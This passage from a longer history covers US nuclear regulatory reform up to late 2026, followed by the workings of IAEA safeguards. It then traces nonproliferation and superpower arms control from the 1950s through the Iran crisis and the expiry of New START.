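The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and required it to consider economic and national security as well as safety. The NRC also had to make it harder for its staff to demand design changes during construction, the reform that the history of the 1970s best supports. But faster licensing can do little about dependence on Russian enriched uranium, which the order was also meant to reduce. In 2023 Russia still supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors used, and replacing it requires new enrichment plants.

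Trump gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish overhauling its rules. By May 2026 it had completed 5 of 27 planned rules (NRC, 2026). In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the work would continue "well into next year" (*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). Most of the largest changes were still proposals when the deadline passed. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September.

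| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using safety evidence from Energy or War Department test reactors | Final in October |
| Faster hearings when opponents contest a licence | Final in October |
| Smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Published in November, due to take effect in February 2027 |
| Simpler licences for microreactors, which are very small factory-built plants | Proposed in May, final rule planned for January 2027 |
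| New approach to radiation protection | Proposed in July, final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July, final rule planned for February 2027 |

The new hearing rule is meant to settle most disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting hearings before the NRC's staff have finished their own review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The change to the advisory committee will probably save less time. The committee, which warned against Fermi 1, would no longer automatically review applications to extend the licences of existing plants. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, presents this as the removal of a bottleneck for 85 renewals and cites the NRC's estimate that it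 would save 87.5 hours of review for each one. For all 85, that comes to less than four years' work for one person.

The radiation proposal has caused more controversy. Regulators have long assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. By a common estimate, the yearly public limit of 100 millirem adds about a 1 in 20,000 risk of fatal cancer. Operators must therefore keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", not merely under the limit. The NRC wants to replace this duty with set precautions that become stricter as workers' doses rise, while leaving the limits unchanged. In ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), Nieh says that this removes ambiguity, and a consultant complains that the old principle made safety a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that permitted doses could rise in some cases while staying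 under the limit.

During the order's first year, the NRC gave TerraPower permission to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, and completed a licence renewal in less than twelve months, its fastest ever. The order was only partly responsible. TerraPower had applied in March 2024, and Congress had told the NRC to speed up its work in a law passed that summer. In 2019, Congress had also required new licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. The NRC finished Part 53 in March 2026, well ahead of schedule, but according to Gayed it had received no applications under the new rules by November.

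A separate order directed the Department of Energy to aim to have three test reactors running by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). They only had to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The Department of Energy (2026) described the fourth as a "zero-power" demonstration, so it showed that the core worked but did not test the plant's ability to generate electricity.

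Trump's larger goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. That would require adding more than 11 gigawatts a year, or about ten reactors the size of Vogtle's. The administration plans $17.5 billion in loans for ten large reactors in total, according to *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026). At Vogtle's prices, the loans would cover a tenth of the cost of those ten reactors.

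Critics also fear that the NRC is losing the independence Congress gave it in 1974. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, and the NRC must now submit its rules to the White House for approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that the president's orders had compromised the agency's independence. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC would not approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline.

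The October rule on test reactors restores part of the old AEC arrangement, because the Department of Energy both promotes new reactors and authorises the tests. The NRC says the rule lets a company cite such an authorisation as evidence that its safety systems work. The company must still show that its commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements and account for any differences in design or location. The protection this gives will depend on how closely the NRC's staff examine the department's evidence, and the president wants their decision within 18 months.

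## Keeping civil nuclear programmes from producing bombs, 1957–2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not stop a government from taking civil nuclear material to make bombs. Its inspectors could only raise the alarm, in the hope that others would respond in time and that the risk of discovery would deter most governments from trying.

### How safeguards work

A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that holds it. Operators keep accounts of the material and report what arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, then weigh, sample and count the material. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in sensitive areas. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than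 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

If the figures do not add up, the IAEA asks the government to explain. Unresolved problems go to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, the agency's statute requires it to report the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

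The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets goals for how soon it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each type of material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
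| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 percent U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 1 year |

Some critics consider these quantities too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the American government has since acknowledged that 4 kg can be enough for a bomb.

Counting fuel at a power station is fairly easy because it comes in large numbered bundles. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to recover the plutonium, is much harder to audit. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Because liquids, powders and scrap can't be measured perfectly, there can be a difference even if no plutonium has been diverted.

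Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the output Japan planned for Rokkasho, and the operator can measure this to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 130 kg seems to be missing. A government that took 8 kg would increase the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent. It would have to take about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, before that chance reached 95 percent.

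Closing the accounts every month would make a sudden large theft stand out, because the error on a month's output of about 670 kg is only 6.7 kg. A slow theft is still hard to see. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel and add up to about 23 kg over a year, but if they come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up to the full 80 kg. In 2003 Japan reported a shortfall of 206 kg at its smaller Tokai plant, accumulated over about 25 years, and later revised it to 59 kg. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen, but gaps that large in the accounts make it impossible to rule out theft from the accounts alone. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and a constant presence.

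### The treaty of 1968

Under the IAEA's early safeguards agreements, a country could run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, closed this gap for its members. Those without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

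Washington and Moscow drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Each expected to be worse off if nuclear weapons spread, even to its own allies, because an ally with a bomb would be harder to control and could drag its protector into a war. China, which had broken with Moscow before testing its first bomb in 1964, was a warning.

The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, partly to discourage the West Germans from building their own bomb, but Soviet leaders saw it as a way of giving them one. Washington let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had agreed on wording that banned any transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. The United States took this to mean that it could still keep weapons under its own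 control in West Germany, and Moscow did not object.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors who faced no inspections. President Johnson offered to open American civil plants too, and in 1971 negotiators settled on a model agreement that limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The compromise brought in the two countries that could most easily have built a bomb, but it left inspectors poorly placed to find undeclared plants.

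### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having any. There are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

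The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Forecasts of the time were based largely on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries never seriously wanted one. India, Pakistan and Israel did want one, and they never joined the treaty. As Downs and colleagues pointed out, states mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep.

In several important cases, American alliances were a major reason that states gave up seeking a bomb. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew a division of troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 and shelved the programme once Washington made clear that the alliance was at stake. Taiwan had belonged to the treaty since 1970 but continued secret weapons work until 1988, when a senior scientist defected to the United States and Washington forced Taiwan to shut down a research reactor.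 Sweden fits this explanation less well, because it had no formal ally. It studied a bomb for about two decades, then gave up the idea in the 1960s amid public opposition and concern about the cost.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the kinds of country that tend to join. Statistical adjustment cannot fully account for governments' secret intentions, but the finding fits the case histories. In South Korea and Taiwan, Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection, and the treaty gave it a clear standard to enforce. The treaty also gave countries such as Japan and Sweden some assurance that their neighbours were under inspection too.

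### Selling the means to make bombs

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes and maintained that the explosion was peaceful. The reactor was not under IAEA safeguards.

The test came as the oil crisis was pushing more countries to buy reactors. American companies had dominated the export market, but in 1974 the United States ran short of capacity to enrich fuel and stopped taking new orders, so customers looked elsewhere. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, then outside the NPT, up to eight reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. American officials accused the Germans of using bomb-making technology to win reactor orders. The Germans suspected, with some reason, that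 the Americans were protecting their own sales, since Westinghouse was building Brazil's first reactor and had hoped to build more.

France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea in 1975 and to Pakistan in 1976. The sales came with safeguards, but a country with a stock of separated plutonium could still expel the inspectors and have bomb parts within weeks.

The United States threatened to withhold reactor loans from South Korea and warned that the alliance would suffer, and South Korea cancelled its order in January 1976. Pakistan kept its contract until France withdrew in 1978, but by then Pakistan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium instead. West Germany refused to cancel its deal with Brazil. Brazil has finished only one of the eight German reactors, and the enrichment method it bought, which forces uranium gas through curved nozzles, never reached commercial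 use.

Any supplier that refused a sale on principle might lose the order to a competitor. In 1975 seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. Members would sell listed items only to buyers who promised not to use them for explosives and accepted safeguards on them, and would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. By then France and West Germany had both announced that they would sell no more reprocessing plants.

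Like CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty and no power to punish a member. Its large advantage over CoCom was that the Soviet bloc belonged to it, so a buyer refused by Western suppliers could not simply turn to Moscow. Commercial interests still limited what members could agree on. France and West Germany resisted a rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, not only on the items they bought. The group adopted that rule in 1992, after Iraq's secret weapons programme had shown how much inspectors could miss.

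### What the inspectors missed

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since it took effect. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it started up, and Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme in secret. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the Tuwaitha research centre, where they found the declared fuel in order.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that scientists at Tuwaitha had been working on enrichment in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited, and that Iraq was building large enrichment plants elsewhere. Iraq was using electromagnetic separators, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had later described in published papers. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would overlook methods they had never heard of, but the earlier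 inspectors in Iraq had overlooked a method that most experts considered obsolete.

The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site at short notice, sometimes two hours, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that may reveal unreported work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can refuse it.

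North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and delayed inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Within months, chemical analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

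In a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The safeguards had detected the cheating quickly, but the response failed, and Fearon's model includes the response in the same delay. More than thirteen years passed between the first evidence of cheating and the first test, and other governments never found a combination of threats and rewards that ended the programme.

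Some of North Korea's enrichment technology came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975, and from the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship bound for Libya with centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Libya gave up its programme that December. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every country to control exports of such goods and to make it illegal to help private groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

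### An exception for India

India never joined the NPT, and from 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred it from most nuclear trade. In 2005 the Bush administration, which wanted India as a partner against a rising China, offered to change that. The group decides by consensus, and several smaller members resisted, but under heavy American pressure it granted India an exemption in September 2008.

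In return for an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards and repeated its promise not to test again. Supporters argued that this brought more of India's industry under inspection than three decades of refusing nuclear trade had. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, and that a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had received the treaty's main civil benefit without giving up the bomb. China soon agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, saying that a contract signed before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The exemption brought more reactors under safeguards but made it harder for the United States to object when another supplier favoured its own partner.

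### Iran from Natanz to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran, an NPT member, pointed out that its safeguards agreement required it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. Building the plant was therefore not a violation in itself, but inspectors soon found that Iran had imported and processed uranium without reporting it. Iran's centrifuges were based on Khan's designs.

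The NPT does not forbid enrichment, but making reactor fuel involves much of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach the 4 percent typical of reactor fuel, and about 163 more to reach 60 percent. Reaching the 90 percent used in weapons then requires removing only about four more, so a country that stocks 60 percent uranium has already done nearly all the enrichment work.

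In 2006 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran kept adding centrifuges. In July 2015 it reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kg of it and run no more than about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

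The deal also included a way around the Security Council veto, which Bernard Baruch had complained about in 1946. If any party accused Iran of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the continued suspension, but none could use its veto to protect Iran.

Opponents objected that the main limits would expire after 10 or 15 years and leave Iran free to build a large enrichment industry. The IAEA, which had no power to keep the United States in the deal, was still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits step by step. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and was enriching to 60 percent by April.

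### War and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the attack. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

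The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what became of its uranium. The last estimate, reported in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left inspectors not knowing what had happened to this stockpile, the material that mattered most.

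Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament. That autumn Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 procedure to restore UN sanctions. IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but a second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. All IAEA fieldwork in Iran stopped that month and resumed only in early June, with one routine inspection of the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026).

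In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium on its own soil, supervised by the IAEA, according to i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) notes that the agency carried out no inspections in Iran during the period before its September report, and by then American and Iranian forces were again exchanging fire.

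On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can both veto action. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, but in November Trump called the June memorandum a "waste of time".

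Grossi told the board in November that Bushehr was the only site his inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) that Iran's nuclear chief had ruled out such visits as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks.

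Iran also argues that whatever inspectors learn could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and help it choose targets. Iran has pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's objection is an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off, and it has a precedent. In the 1990s, American intelligence used a separate UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. But secrecy that might protect the uranium from bombing would also hide its diversion to a weapon, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves.

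### The review conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The conference that ended in New York in May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to produce one. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over the nuclear power station that Russia had seized in Ukraine.

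Andrei Belousov, the head of Russia's delegation, blamed American and Israeli actions in his interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*. But the quarrel goes beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the 1968 bargain, in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

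A failed conference does not change any country's legal obligations. The treaty does not need renewing because members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and North Korea is still the only country to have announced its withdrawal. But many countries without nuclear weapons agreed to the extension in return for promises of progress on disarmament, and they can no longer use an expiry date to press the nuclear powers to keep those promises.

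## Limits the nuclear powers placed on each other, 1958–2026

In 1958, ten years before the nuclear powers promised in the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament, three of them began talks on a narrower limit, a test ban. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. A ban would end such fallout and slow the development of new weapons, since few generals would trust an untested warhead.

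In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They proposed about 170 monitoring stations around the world. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated. No treaty required the pause, and the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in September 1961, conducting more than 50 tests in a little over two months.

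### Earthquakes and inspections

Underground tests were the hardest to police because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph is a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so some seismographs record a push and others a pull. The difference is clear in a strong shock, but in a weak and distant one the first movement can disappear into the background vibration from wind, traffic and ocean waves. The Geneva scientists estimated that, even with all their stations working, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like underground explosions of about five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

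They had based that estimate largely on one American test. Further tests that October produced weaker signals than expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would shake the ground up to 300 times less. A five-kiloton test could then look like 17 tonnes of explosive. In a 1966 American experiment, the reduction was about 70 times. That was still large, but digging such a cavity in secret would be difficult.

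The Americans therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors to look for drilling and radioactivity. They first asked for about 20 visits a year. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said this would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. President Kennedy lowered the request to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

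Suppose there are 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits give a 3 percent chance of finding the test, and seven give 7 percent. If ten of the 100 are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 27 and 53 percent. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. The difference between three and seven visits therefore mattered little for detecting a single test but a good deal for detecting a series of tests.

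Khrushchev also worried about spying, because foreign inspectors might discover how few long-range missiles he had. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where critics thought even seven visits were too few. The two sides never agreed on how large an area a team could search or who would fly it there.

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests and finished a treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Fallout declined sharply, but the arms race did not slow much. The American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground testing programme a condition of their support, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

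A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arguments over alleged Soviet cheating held it up in the Senate during the Reagan administration, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Much of the evidence of cheating came from a mistake about geology. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

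In 1996 the UN adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Chernenko reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a specified list have done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The largest nuclear powers have instead observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, but it now looks less secure. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that American statements about preparing for tests threatened the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Latter's idea of muffling a test in a cavity is also being debated again. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect muffled tests of the kind that China allegedly conducts.

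### Counting what satellites could see

American spy satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and Soviet satellites were soon photographing the United States. Analysts could count missile silos, which took many months to dig and were hard to hide from above, and the missile tubes on submarines in shipyards. But they could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The superpowers therefore limited launchers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and neither had to admit inspectors.

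Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might hope to strike first and survive the weakened reply, so its rival would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. The treaty prohibited nationwide defences. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota and shut it within months, because Congress thought it was not worth the money.

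The second agreement froze launchers for five years, at unequal numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at signing, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most launchers of both kinds | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The totals are smaller than the sums of the two rows above them because a country could reach its submarine limit only by retiring older launchers. The Soviet Union gained a lead of 38 percent in launchers and American recognition as an equal. The United States, which had no plans to add silos of its own, stopped a Soviet silo programme that had grown quickly since the mid-1960s. It also kept its advantages in the areas the agreement left out: about three times as many long-range bombers, more than twice as many strategic warheads, and a lead of several years in fitting missiles with multiple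 warheads, each aimed at a different target.

Negotiators had not limited multiple warheads, so the arms race shifted to them in the 1970s, as an earlier naval race had shifted to cruisers. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones, adding 1,100 warheads without building any new silos. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s. By the mid-1980s each side had around 10,000 strategic warheads.

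The unequal launcher numbers angered Senator Henry Jackson, who persuaded Congress to ask for equality in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same ceilings for both sides. It also dealt with the hidden warheads by counting every missile of a given type as carrying several if a country had ever tested that type with several. The Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both governments still roughly kept to it until the United States deliberately exceeded one of its limits in 1986.

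### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 with American missiles in West Germany, Britain and Italy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated every ground-launched missile on either side with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

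Satellites alone could not check compliance, because mobile missiles fit inside sheds. Inspectors visited bases, watched workers blow up or crush missiles, and returned at short notice to look for hidden ones. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The factory had stopped making the SS-20 but still made a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage, and the inspectors could X-ray what left the plant. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a factory in Utah. A total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single forbidden missile would prove a violation.

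Inspection methods had improved since 1963, but politics had changed more. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and needed Western governments to believe him. In 1986 he let American scientists install seismographs near the main Soviet test site, and his government accepted foreign inspections of its military exercises. Washington had long demanded inspections anywhere at short notice, partly because it expected Moscow to refuse. When Moscow became willing to accept them, American intelligence agencies and arms makers objected to Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and in August 1987 the United States reduced its demands.

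The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules and allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers, including empty ones, at 800, to slow any attempt to exceed the limits quickly. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts removed its nose and covered the warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered objects without seeing their design. This procedure addressed the trade-off between transparency and security in a practical way, and the two countries used it or a similar one for a quarter of a century.

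### Violations and exits

In 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide interceptors over its interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking satellites, but it was most likely meant to close a gap in Soviet warning coverage more cheaply than legal radars on the frozen northern coast. It took six years and a change of leadership in Moscow before the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The government dismantled it before it ever worked.

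In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required for the United States to leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted to defend the whole country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. Russia's immediate response was mild, and Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a short treaty on further cuts in May 2002. But in 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American defences. The United States has only 44 interceptors for defending the whole country, fewer than the treaty would have allowed. Russian planners worry about how many might follow, and Golden Dome, the space-based shield that Trump announced in 2025, has given them more reason to worry.

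The INF Treaty ended after a dispute over one missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and cruise missiles are easy to conceal, so the United States had to rely on intelligence that it would not fully publish. It left the treaty in August 2019. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, which gave American planners another reason to leave. The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises the withdrawal as a judgment that the treaty no longer served American national security.

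### The end of New START

New START lasted longest, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that France and Britain join future talks. He promised to respect the numerical limits, but Russia stopped exchanging data and the United States followed. American officials later found no large breach but thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that they reached that judgment from satellites and other intelligence. Monitoring without inspectors could therefore still detect fairly small changes, though not with confidence.

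In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good but never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Diplomats had also discussed an informal six-month understanding, but American officials did not confirm it.

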